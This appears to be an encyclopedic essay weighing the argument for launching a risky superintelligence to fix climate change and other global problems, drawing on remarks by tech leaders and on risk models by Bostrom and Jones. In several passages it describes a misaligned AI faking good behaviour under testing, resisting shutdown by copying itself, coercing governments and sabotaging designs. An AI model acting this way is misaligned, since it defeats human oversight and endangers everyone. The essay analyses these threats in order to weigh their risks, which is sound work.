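# Deploying a powerful AI as a desperate measure to solve global problems

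## The argument for launching a dangerous AI in an emergency

The desperate-measure argument is that people should launch a dangerous AI because the situation without it is bad enough to justify the risk. The AI is usually a superintelligence (a system much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) or something close to one. The situation is usually climate change, disease, war or poverty. In public, people mostly make only parts of the argument, and many of those parts come from technology executives talking about the climate.

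Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, spoke at a summit on AI and energy on 26 September 2024 (Special Competitive Studies Project, *Memo to the President on AI & Energy*, 2024). According to ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’*, the interviewer asked whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep pace with its climate goals. Schmidt had already said that AI's needs would swamp the savings from measures such as better batteries and smaller losses in power lines. He answered that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", and blamed a lack of organisation. He granted that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", and added that constraint would leave the problem in place.

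Schmidt's claim was narrower than some headlines suggested. He was answering a question about electricity, not discussing whether to release a system that might turn on its makers, and "the problem" in his sentence could mean the power consumption of data centres or climate change as a whole. He did call AI "the arrival of an alien intelligence" that people do not understand, and he conceded that they might make mistakes in using it, so he accepted some risk from the technology itself, without saying how much. The remark is relevant here for its reasoning, which is that we will miss the goal whatever we do, so restraint achieves nothing and we may as well gamble.

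Schmidt also stands to gain if the gamble goes ahead. He put tens of millions of dollars into the AI company Anthropic in 2021 and owns about 1% of it, according to unnamed sources in *Eric Schmidt’s Anthropic stake set for huge windfall* (The Straits Times, 2026). The article also lists investments in Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs. As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026) put the possible value of his stake at $20 billion. It was worth a little under half that at the company's previous valuation. He also co-founded and chairs Bolt, a data-centre developer that had raised $150 million by January, according to Fortune (2026). His financial interests don't make his estimate of AI's prospects wrong, but they do make it an interested party's, and he offered no other evidence for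 it on the day.

Three days before Schmidt spoke, Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made a larger promise. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) wrote that triumphs such as "fixing the climate", a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics" would "eventually become commonplace". He thought superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. Altman did not appeal to an emergency in the essay. He expected the triumphs to come "incrementally" and did not argue that the climate would be lost without them.

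Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, came closer to the full argument in April 2025. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he said of climate change, "I don't think we're going to solve that in any other way", meaning other than by more technology, including technology that AI helps to develop. He doubted that collective action would come quickly enough to matter, and said he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was on its way. Two months earlier, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he had said that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that such agreement seems very hard to reach: "Just look at climate." The two remarks are in tension, because governments too disorganised to cut emissions are probably also too disorganised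 to supervise an AI meant to do it for them.

### What counts as a launch, and as an emergency

To launch an AI is to put it to work in the world with enough power and freedom that the step may be irreversible. A government launches an AI if it gives the system control of laboratories, factories or weapons and lets it act for weeks on its own judgement, whereas a company that offers a chatbot it can withdraw overnight has only released a product. A step is irreversible if undoing it is impossible, or so difficult or disruptive that nobody could do it in time. For example, engineers could in principle rebuild a power grid to run without the AI that manages it, but a country cannot go without electricity for the years the work would take.

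Such a system could be dangerous because its aims may not be the ones its developers intended. Developers train an AI, rather than writing in its aims directly, by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well on the tasks they set, and many different aims can produce the same good scores. A system that pursues people's welfare and a system that pursues high marks behave alike as long as helping people earns the marks. They behave differently in situations that training did not cover, and an emergency is likely to create many of those. An AI that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend is misaligned, and one capable enough to tell a test from real use could behave well until the testing stops. By then the launch may be impossible to undo. A misaligned AI has a reason to resist being switched off, because almost any aim is easier to reach for a system that keeps running.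 A very capable one might manage to resist by copying itself to other computers or anticipating the people trying to stop it. Schmidt (2025), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that human-level AI carries risks of unpredictable "emergent behavior" and that humans must remain in control.

An emergency is a severe, near harm that requires action before normal procedures can finish. A new virus whose cases double every few days clearly qualifies. Climate change fits this definition less well. The harm is severe and some of it has arrived, but it builds up over decades, which is long enough for parliaments to pass laws and utilities to build power stations. Schmidt and Hassabis describe a society that has had time to act and has not used it. Whether that society faces an emergency matters because safety testing is one of the normal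 procedures, and an emergency launch would cut it short.

A last resort is an option that people take only when every less dangerous option has failed or would fail. A remedy can fail because it does not work or because nobody applies it. In a commentary on Altman's and Schmidt's promises, Elsayed-Ali (2025) points out that many of the technologies needed for net-zero emissions already exist, but that conflicting political, economic and financial interests hold them back. Since safer remedies are available and people decline to use them in full, AI could be a last resort for the climate only if a confident forecast of continued refusal counts as failure. Counting it is not absurd, since a patient whose family will never agree to the safe treatment is in real trouble. But it lets people who could help to apply the safer remedy use their own expected inaction as a reason for the dangerous one.

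### The five premises

Put together from these pieces, the argument runs as follows.

1. Without the AI, a grave harm will occur.
2. The AI would probably prevent that harm in time.
3. Nothing safer would prevent it.
4. The expected loss from launching now is smaller than the expected loss from waiting or from never launching.
5. The people who decide are entitled to take the risk on behalf of everyone.

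If all five hold, someone should launch the AI now.

An example from outside climate policy illustrates the first three premises, which describe the predicament. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the United States is "1,000% going to go bankrupt" without AI and robots, and that "Nothing else will solve the national debt". Fortune (2026) noted some complications. Musk himself expects the flood of new goods and services to lower prices, which would increase the debt in real terms, so AI could make the problem worse (premise 2). The country also borrows in its own currency, the world's reserve currency, and its central bank can buy the bonds, which makes outright default less likely (premise 1, and to some extent premise 3). The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns on the deficit, did warn that some form of crisis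 is "almost inevitable" without a change of course, but changing course would be safer than launching a superintelligence.

Premise 4 introduces the danger of the AI. Expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. The choice is between the launch risk, which is the probability that launching the AI causes a catastrophe, and the background risk, which is the harm and danger that continue as long as nobody launches it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares this choice to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it.

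Someone who cared only about expected loss could drop premises 1 to 3 as separate requirements, because a harm that is merely likely would just count for less in the calculation. The argument includes them for two reasons. First, it is hard to see how launching anything that might kill everyone could reduce expected loss unless the harm is grave, the AI would probably remedy it, and there are no alternatives. Second, many people think that a very dangerous act must not only minimise expected loss but also be a last resort, even if some safer course would have a slightly higher expected loss.

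Premise 4 also involves comparing three options, which are launching now, launching later after more testing, and never launching. Launching today could be better than never launching and still be worse than launching in five years. Schmidt mentioned only two options, betting on AI or constraining it. Musk came closer to the option of waiting when he explained his cuts to federal spending as an attempt to slow the debt until AI and robots could raise growth. If a measure like that works, it weakens the case for an early launch, even among people who are sure that only AI can ultimately solve the problem. None of the four men gave a probability of success or catastrophe in these remarks, so they offered reasons why one might hope premise 4 is true but did not establish it.

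Premise 5 concerns authority, and it can fail even if the arithmetic is right. In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, asks for independent scientists to estimate the odds and downsides of any such bet. He objects to leaving it to "a few billionaires" and to companies whose leaders nobody elected. He also thinks Schmidt's financial stake deserves to be taken seriously, since someone who proposes a bet and profits when others accept it is a poor choice to set the odds. Marcus's further complaint, that AI systems could not reason reliably about river-crossing puzzles, was about the systems of 2024. A defender of the bet can answer that refusing it also imposes a risk on everyone, including people who will die of the unsolved problem and who had no vote either.

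### Three versions of the argument

The same five premises can support three different proposals, but a reason that justifies one may be far too weak to justify another.

Schmidt's proposal is to bet on AI development while a problem gets worse. Companies build data centres year by year rather than launching an AI on a single day, and governments can change their minds at each step, although the carbon dioxide stays in the air. The bet most obviously fails if AI arrives late or disappoints after adding to the damage. Elsayed-Ali reports that Google's emissions had risen by 48% since 2019 and Microsoft's by 29% since 2020, largely because of data centres. ITPro cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the data-centre industry will emit 2.5 billion tons of carbon through 2030, about three times what it would without generative AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project was more hopeful, writing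 in its memo that, with planning, AI's demand for power could speed up the move to clean energy. Either way, the bet risks a hotter planet, which is grave but much less bad than everyone dying, so premise 4 is easier to satisfy.

Releasing a finished system that its makers know to be risky is different from betting on development. Suppose a laboratory has built a superintelligence, its tests suggest that the system may be misaligned, and a pandemic is spreading that the system could probably stop. The desperate-measure argument, in its proper form, is that the laboratory should launch the system anyway. It would take on the full launch risk in a single decision, perhaps with only an afternoon to make it. Nothing that Schmidt, Altman, Hassabis or Musk said in the remarks above commits them to this argument, and Eadicicco and Stewart report in *Google’s DeepMind CEO says there are bigger risks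 to worry about* that Hassabis has listed the control of autonomous AI among his chief concerns. But betting on development does lead towards such a decision. If the bet pays off, somebody will have the finished system while the problem it was built for is still getting worse, and will have to decide whether the system is safe enough to use.

In the remaining version, the emergency is AI itself. A developer believes that a rival will soon launch something worse, and wants to use its own AI to stop all other projects first, which some safety researchers call a pivotal act. The grave harm in premise 1 is the rival's launch, and the safer alternatives in premise 3 are treaties, regulation and persuasion rather than vaccines or solar panels. Unlike preparing to fight a pandemic, preparing for a pivotal act could make the emergency worse, because a rival may well hurry if it learns that someone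 is planning to shut it down. Hassabis warned in the Axios interview that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe. In his testimony two months later, Schmidt told Congress that the United States is in a race with China and must win it, but he also urged the two countries to keep talking about the dangers they share.

All three proposals differ from using limited AI tools in science and medicine, which raises none of these difficulties. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 solved what Hassabis and Manyika call a "fifty-year grand challenge", predicts the structure of proteins but does not act on its predictions. If a prediction is wrong, a biologist loses some time in the lab. Anyone can stop using the program. The same is true of programs that forecast when an electrical transformer will fail or help a grid operator waste less power, both of which the Special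 Competitive Studies Project counts among the neglected uses of AI in energy.

Marcus accuses Schmidt of conflating these kinds of AI. He argues that large general-purpose models consume most of the power, while the specialised systems that might help with the climate get little of the money. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a pioneer of machine learning, as saying that large language models are not the AI that climate work needs. This matters for premise 3, because if limited tools can do the job, there is a safer option and the dangerous AI is not a last resort. Anyone making the desperate-measure argument therefore has to show that such tools would fall short, and cannot cite AlphaFold's success in support. Whether using a system counts as a launch depends on how much it may do unsupervised, which can change over time. A program that advises the operators of a power grid is a tool, but if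 the operators are gone and the grid cannot run without the program, using it is hard to distinguish from a launch, even if nobody decided on one.

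## Whether a powerful AI could solve climate change or social problems

An AI can prevent a harm only if it can remove whatever is holding up the remedy. In most global problems, the obstacle is a mixture of three things. People may lack knowledge, such as a material for better batteries, a drug, or a way to get cheap power from nuclear fusion. They may not have built what they need, such as power plants, grids or clinics. They may not have agreed on who will pay and who will give something up. For example, doctors have had a polio vaccine since 1955 and health services have delivered it almost everywhere, but the wild virus survives, partly because armed groups and distrustful families keep vaccinators out of a few districts. A better vaccine would do little to change that. Ending war and poverty depends even more on agreement, since a peace treaty needs no scientific discovery and the most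 direct remedy for poverty is money that other people would have to give up.

### What more intelligence adds

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the AI company in which Schmidt has his stake, was optimistic about what "powerful AI" could do about such problems. By this he means, among other things, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, a definition he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. Amodei has as much to gain from such forecasts as Schmidt does, but he also explained at some length what would limit these systems.

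Economists ask how much one more worker or acre adds to output when everything else stays the same, and Amodei asks the same about intelligence. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from extra pilots once it is out of planes.

Amodei lists five factors that can limit what greater intelligence achieves, and an online simulator, *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, lets users see how they slow progress in different fields. Experiments take time, because cells divide and patients recover at their own pace. Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists, for example, have more theories than their accelerators can test. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far better forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws,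 habits and people's refusal to change can also block progress, and Amodei counts nuclear power among the inventions that work but that regulation and misplaced fears have held back. Finally, physical laws set limits that nobody can overcome.

Intelligence helps most where knowledge is missing. By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and were doing a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, so it would be a mistake to reject premise 2 on the ground that AI cannot make discoveries. But Amodei's factors matter least in mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory or permit and a computer can check it. They matter more for drugs, which need trials in people, and for fusion reactors, which have to run for years before anyone knows how well their walls last.

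Suppose a new type of power station needs ten years of research, five years of dispute over sites and subsidies, and fifteen years of construction. An AI that does the research a hundred times faster cuts the total from thirty years to just over twenty. Making the research a thousand times faster saves only about another month. To cut the total much further, the AI would have to speed up the construction or settle the dispute sooner.

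Amodei expects intelligence to gradually find ways around some of the other bottlenecks, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace slow experiments on animals. A critic on the web forum LessWrong, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, finds even this too cautious and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks are unavoidable. But in an interview that appears in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at this than 100 million geniuses. The disagreement matters for premise 3. If Amodei is right, a system well short of the most dangerous kind would yield most of the benefit, which leaves less reason to launch anything stronger, whereas if the critic is right, the strongest system might achieve things that weaker systems could not.

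### Climate change in figures

The planet's surface was on average about 1.47°C warmer from January to September 2026 than in 1850–1900, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that in October the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C of warming by 2100 if countries continue their current policies, and 2.6°C if they also keep all their pledges. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the International Energy Agency expects at least 2.4°C.

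Warming on that scale would do grave harm, so premise 1 seems true. But these projections, unlike the forecast of an asteroid's path, depend on what governments choose to do. A year earlier, UNEP projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully delivered their pledges, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). The United States then left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, a decision that no scientific discovery would have prevented. UNEP had expected the withdrawal, together with the country's policies in favour of fossil fuels, to add about a tenth of a degree, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

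The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. It can still bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, after a peak of 1.7–1.8°C, but only by cutting emissions 45% by 2035, and current pledges would cut them by only 11–15% (UNEP figures, reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026)). Countries could make much of the cut with equipment that factories already sell, as Elsayed-Ali argued. The largest gap in knowledge concerns carbon removal. The same path requires removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century and storing it permanently, and UNEP calls our ability to do that uncertain (summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026)). An AI that found a much cheaper way to capture the gas would remove a real obstacle.

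AI also adds to emissions, though by less than the public debate over data centres might suggest. In April 2026 the IEA reported that data centres had used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and it expected them to use about 950 in 2030, around 3% of world demand. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their emissions at about 350 million tonnes in 2035, up from the 180 million that The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) gives for 2025. The 2035 figure equals about 0.6% of the world's total emissions in 2025. The true footprint is larger, because the 180 million figure excludes emissions from making chips and from producing steel and cement for the buildings, according to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*.

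AI could also reduce emissions. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final consumption, if the barriers to wider use are removed. If the saved energy would have produced average emissions per unit, that is a little over a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly three times what the data centres would emit. According to UNEP, even if countries met the pledges that depend on foreign aid, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the path back to 1.5°C, so the saving would close only a small part of the gap. Economic growth may also cancel the saving, since the IEA calculates that extra growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1–4% in the same year.

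These estimates cover existing uses of AI and leave out what a superintelligence might invent, such as a fusion reactor cheap enough to replace coal. But people would have to build thousands of those reactors, and the AI companies' own experience suggests that would be hard. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and five of them now spend more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. They have some of the best AI in existence and strong reasons to hurry. Yet the IEA describes a scramble for grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips, and local opposition to new data centres. Some American developers plan to burn gas on site instead of waiting for the grid. To get a reliable supply, they would have to install 30–70% more generating capacity than they need, and the IEA doubts that generating power on site is necessarily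 quicker.

UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the present level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. If an invention took twenty years to spread and nothing else changed, emissions in the meantime would add about 0.4°C.

### The dilemma of advice and power

The main difficulty for premise 2 is getting governments to agree. They can ignore an AI that only advises them, as they ignore human advisers, but an AI that can override them has the kind of power that makes a failed launch catastrophic.

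Governments already receive plenty of advice on climate change. UNEP's October report was its seventeenth on the gap between what countries promise and what the climate requires. But Health Policy Watch's *World Has Missed 1.5C Warming Target, UN Declares* describes an "ongoing deadlock" over phasing out fossil fuels, and the Antalya conference failed to adopt a goal of 35% electrification by 2035. A superintelligence would write a better report, with more accurate forecasts and cheaper ways to reach the same target. A coal-exporting country that didn't act on the earlier reports could still decline to act, even if it understood the science, because giving up coal would cost it money.

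To overcome such a refusal, an AI would have to shut power stations that their owners want to keep open, in countries that have armies. It would also have to detect evasion and withstand attempts to switch it off, since the losers would certainly try. These same abilities would increase the damage a misaligned AI could do, because it could use them for its own aims and nobody would have the means to stop it.

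In *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021), Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, considers whether an authority equipped with AI should govern people for the sake of their own survival if, left free, they would go on consuming until the climate became unbearable. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a ruler would live in constant fear of one another and so have reason to hand their freedom to an all-powerful sovereign. In the green version, people fear a ruined planet more than their neighbours. The authority might not even need force, because it could nudge people by arranging their choices so that most of them do what it wants without feeling restricted.

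Coeckelbergh rejects the bargain. He thinks that freedom includes being able to live well with others, and that people have to create the conditions for it together, through politics. He does not defend a liberty to do whatever one likes. His objection would stand even if the AI were perfectly aligned and emissions fell on schedule, because people would have lost their say in how they live. One could answer that floods and famines also destroy freedom, and that a few decades of obedience might be justified if it prevented them. That answer assumes the obedience would end. Hobbes gives subjects no right to take their power back, and people who had launched a Green Leviathan might also lack the means to do so.

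Hobbes's solution is also difficult in practice because his sovereign draws its authority from a covenant among everyone it will rule. States that cannot agree on a target for electrification are unlikely to agree to obey an AI, so some state or company would have to impose it on the others. Whoever did so would also have to decide what to tell it. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Oxford, argues that a superintelligent AI would be difficult to instruct sensibly, regardless of whether it would want to follow the instructions. The instruction "Stop global warming", for example, does not settle how much warming to accept, how much poor countries may emit as they grow, or whose mines should close first. Negotiators have argued over these questions for decades, and an order to the AI would settle them in favour of whoever wrote it.

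An AI with no formal authority that tries to persuade governments is either an adviser or a holder of power, depending on how it persuades them. If it relies on good reasons, it is an adviser, better than human advisers but just as easy to dismiss for anyone who benefits from dismissing it. If people cannot in practice resist its persuasion, it has power over them, and its makers should count that power when they estimate the risk of launching it.

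### How a deadlock might end without force

The dilemma holds only if the interests behind a refusal stay the same, and technology can change them. A country that will not give up coal to protect the climate may still do so because another energy source is cheaper. Nobody then has to overrule the country or even convince it that the climate matters.

Recent energy history gives this reply considerable support. According to UNEP, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since countries adopted the Paris Agreement. Evans reports that many countries are now electrifying to protect their own energy supply after the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which caused what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history. They are doing so even though the conference failed to adopt a common goal. The IEA thinks the world's carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked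 in 2025, although UNEP considers it too soon to say whether total greenhouse-gas emissions are peaking. An AI that halved the price of batteries would also encourage countries to electrify, and no government would have to take its advice on anything else.

Carbon removal is harder to achieve in this way. Taking carbon dioxide out of the air earns nothing unless somebody pays for it, and everyone benefits whether they have paid or not. At $100 a tonne, removing UNEP's 320 billion tonnes would cost $32 trillion. If an AI brought the price down to $10 a tonne, the total would be $3.2 trillion over the rest of the century, which the world could easily afford, but countries would still have to agree on how to divide it. Cheap technology can therefore make a disagreement manageable without ending it. It can also create new opponents, because cheap solar power ruins coal mine owners, who may have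 enough political influence to obstruct it.

People also don't always take up available savings. In an IEA survey of energy companies, a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using more AI. Other barriers were scattered data and worries about privacy and cybersecurity. The remedies are training and better rules on data, rather than a more capable model.

AI could also help with the bargaining itself, though how much depends on why the talks are failing. Sometimes the parties overlook a deal that would suit them all, and a mediator with a good model of everyone's costs might find it. Sometimes they distrust one another's promises, and a system that compares satellite images with official reports could detect cheating. Two governments may go to war because each overrates its own army, and a forecast they both trusted might make a settlement look better. But if one side does better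 by refusing, a mediator can't help much unless somebody offers that side compensation. Amodei is less confident that AI can reduce inequality and bring about economic growth than that it can invent fundamental technologies, because people constrain economies in so many ways.

None of this requires launching a powerful AI. Engineers can build a cheap battery from a design on paper, and an AI can mediate disputes without controlling a power station.

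### Safer uses of the same AI

That matters for premise 3, that nothing safer would prevent the harm. The safer options include more cautious ways of using AI, as well as treaties and solar panels.

Developers can build narrow systems for a single kind of task. AlphaFold is one, and others spot methane leaks or reduce the energy that a factory wastes. People who expect a great deal from AI can still prefer systems with a limited role. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, calls AI "our best shot at accelerating scientific discovery, economic growth, and human well-being" in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He has also said that the "humanist" superintelligence he wants would tend to specialise in particular domains and stay within limits, rather than act with a high degree of autonomy.

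A laboratory that already has a general superintelligence could restrict it to proposing designs for people to check. The AI would describe a catalyst or a vaccine, and chemists or doctors would make and test it. This works well wherever checking is much easier than inventing. Anyone with the right equipment can test whether a battery holds its charge, even if nobody understands how the AI designed it.

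Some designs are much harder to check. A fault in a genetically altered crop might appear only after years in open fields, and a misaligned AI could introduce one on purpose. The checkers can reject any design they cannot test, though they would lose some good ones. They would also have to stay sceptical of an adviser that knows far more than they do and has often been right. This arrangement still carries risk, and it would fail if the AI found a way to act beyond its makers' control. But it gives people a chance to catch a mistake before anyone carries out the plan, which a launch may not do.

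When a task does require the AI to act, its operators can extend its authority in stages. They might let it run one regional grid for a year, with a human crew on duty who can take over at any moment, and give it a second region only if the first year goes well. This approach is more likely to reveal an incompetent AI than a deceitful one. Even so, a failure in the first year would black out one region rather than a continent, and the crew would still know how to run the grid without the AI.

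These precautions are slow, but that is a weak objection in the case of climate change because checking is a small part of the delay. Another year of tests matters less when a technology takes fifteen years to build anyway. Dropping the checks also would not persuade a reluctant government to sign a climate agreement.

Premises 2 and 3 are therefore difficult to satisfy together. An AI could probably supply a great deal of missing knowledge, but it would mostly need only to propose designs. Where people refuse to act, proposals may not be enough, and an AI would need the power Coeckelbergh describes to overcome the refusal. The premises are easiest to satisfy together when harm spreads faster than people can check the AI's proposals. Suppose that infections with an engineered virus are doubling every two days, and the only hope is a new drug that automated factories must start making within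 a week. Human review might then cause more deaths than it prevents, and nobody would need to coerce a population desperate for the drug. An AI that controlled the factories could succeed where an adviser would be too late. Even then, a government that had set up rapid trials and reserve factories beforehand might be able to use the design without handing over control.

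## How much risk the benefits could justify

Even if an AI would probably prevent a grave harm and nothing safer would, launching it might do more damage than the harm itself. The simplest test of premise 4 is whether launching now would be better than never launching, leaving aside the option of launching later.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues in detail that a very high launch risk could be worth taking. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine changes radically. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who needs a bypass operation. Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but a player who puts the revolver down goes on living, while the patient has perhaps several months without the operation.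 Her risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation could kill her this afternoon, but if it succeeds, she gains many years in better health, so she may sensibly accept a risk that would be mad for a healthy person.

His "go/no-go model" turns this comparison into arithmetic. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. People who never faced a higher risk than that would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the launch risk, which here means the probability that the AI kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

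(1 − x) × 1400 > 40,

which is true as long as x is below about 97%.

The general form of the condition is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

Here m0 is the yearly death rate without the AI, and m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch. If a death rate never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so 40 years corresponds to an m0 of 2.5%. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. When the two are equal, the formula gives the 97% limit again. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives a limit of 98.6% if life after the launch is twice as good, and 99.7% if it is ten times as good. If the AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

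These are averages, and most people are not in the heart patient's position. If a successful launch added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with five years left would live longer on average at any launch risk below 80%, but for a child with 80 years left the limit is 20%. Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

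### Problems that would kill some people

Ending ageing accounts for nearly all of the difference between 40 years and 1,400. Bostrom's model assumes that people who no longer age would die at the same rate as healthy young adults in rich countries do today, mostly from external causes such as accidents. He calls this conservative, since a superintelligence could probably prevent many of those deaths. The 97% limit therefore includes almost no benefit from ending wars or stabilising the climate.

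Anyone who wants to launch an AI for those purposes needs a different calculation. The one that follows is only an illustration and comes from neither Bostrom nor his critics. Suppose that a problem will kill a share d of all people if nobody launches the AI. If somebody does launch it, it kills everyone with probability x. If it doesn't, it prevents the problem with probability s, and otherwise the share d die anyway. As a share of the population, expected deaths are d without the launch and x + (1 − x)(1 − s)d with it. Launching therefore reduces expected deaths only if

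x < s·d / (1 − (1 − s)·d).

A war that killed 80 million people, about as many as the Second World War, would kill 1% of the people now alive. If the AI had a 50% chance of preventing it, launching the AI would reduce expected deaths only if the chance of it killing everyone were below about 0.5%. If that chance were 5%, launching would raise expected deaths from 80 million to about 440 million.

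| Share of people the problem would kill (d) | Highest launch risk if s = 10% | If s = 50% | If s = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 33% | 47% |
| 100% | anything below 100% | anything below 100% | anything below 100% |

If the problem would otherwise kill everyone, the formula makes any launch risk short of certainty acceptable, even if the AI has only a small chance of success. People who will all die anyway lose nothing by trying, at least if death is close. If death is further off, a failed launch could shorten their lives, and the formula counts only deaths, not lost years. The bottom row applies only when extinction is otherwise certain. If an engineered virus had a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of killing nobody, the expected share of deaths would be 10%, and the second row would apply.

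Climate change also destroys homes, incomes and species, so a calculation that counts only deaths understates how much risk would be worth taking to stop it. Still, if a disaster killed 1% of people, its other harms would have to count for about 17 times as much as the deaths to justify a 10% launch risk at even odds of success.

A superintelligence launched to fix the climate might also cure ageing, but then the case for launching it would rest mostly on ageing. Anyone making that case would also have to show that nothing safer, such as an AI that only proposes treatments for doctors to test, could slow ageing. Bostrom accepts that if specialised AI or ordinary research produced effective anti-ageing therapies, the best date for a launch might be much later.

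### Higher incomes

Poverty also makes lives worse in ways that a count of deaths misses. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones includes income when he compares AI's benefits with the danger of extinction. He begins with an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year it runs. Studies of how much people pay to avoid danger suggest that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, some six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore about as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The extra growth is worth 10%, so running the AI for another year is worthwhile. If the yearly risk were 2%, it would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and nobody should switch the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures to show how much the answer depends on them.

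As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so at some point they should stop the AI. The right time to stop depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of one in three. Economists more often assume that extra income loses its value faster and that well-being approaches a ceiling. On a standard version of that assumption, with a risk aversion of 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total extinction risk of 4%.

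In a second model, Jones treats the launch as a single gamble, as Bostrom does. With a risk aversion of 2, people should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. Even infinite consumption raises the limit only to about 7%, because well-being has a ceiling. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. With a risk aversion of 3, halving the death rate raises the limit from 1.9% to 26.5%. Extra years don't lose value the way extra money does, and Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units". Bostrom's formula would allow a risk of 50% for the same reduction in the death rate. Jones's limits are lower mainly because he gives less weight to later years.

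In two quite different models, therefore, longer lives could justify a large launch risk, but greater wealth mostly could not. In 2023 Amodei put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 25%, a range Häggström (2025) cites in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. If Amodei is right, an AI that only made people richer would fail Jones's test at a risk aversion of 2 or 3, and an AI that doubled their lifespans would pass.

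Jones points out that very poor people gain far more from each extra dollar than rich people do and might sensibly gamble for much higher living standards, while the rich would be much less willing. But launching a powerful AI to end poverty would expose both groups to the same risk, and the rich could reduce poverty at far less risk by giving up some of their money.

### What living people want besides longer lives

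Bostrom's model takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, finds this striking in a philosopher who made his name partly by writing about future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the passage announcing this restriction a "deniability clause". He fears that it lets Bostrom argue for haste and then, if anyone is alarmed, disown the conclusion as merely what one moral view implies.

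In online discussions of the paper, Bostrom has said that he does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixed view, and that it is useful for philosophers to work out what each part implies before combining them. He also argues that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far less on nuclear waste and the climate than on benefits for people alive today, and they leave large debts to their successors.

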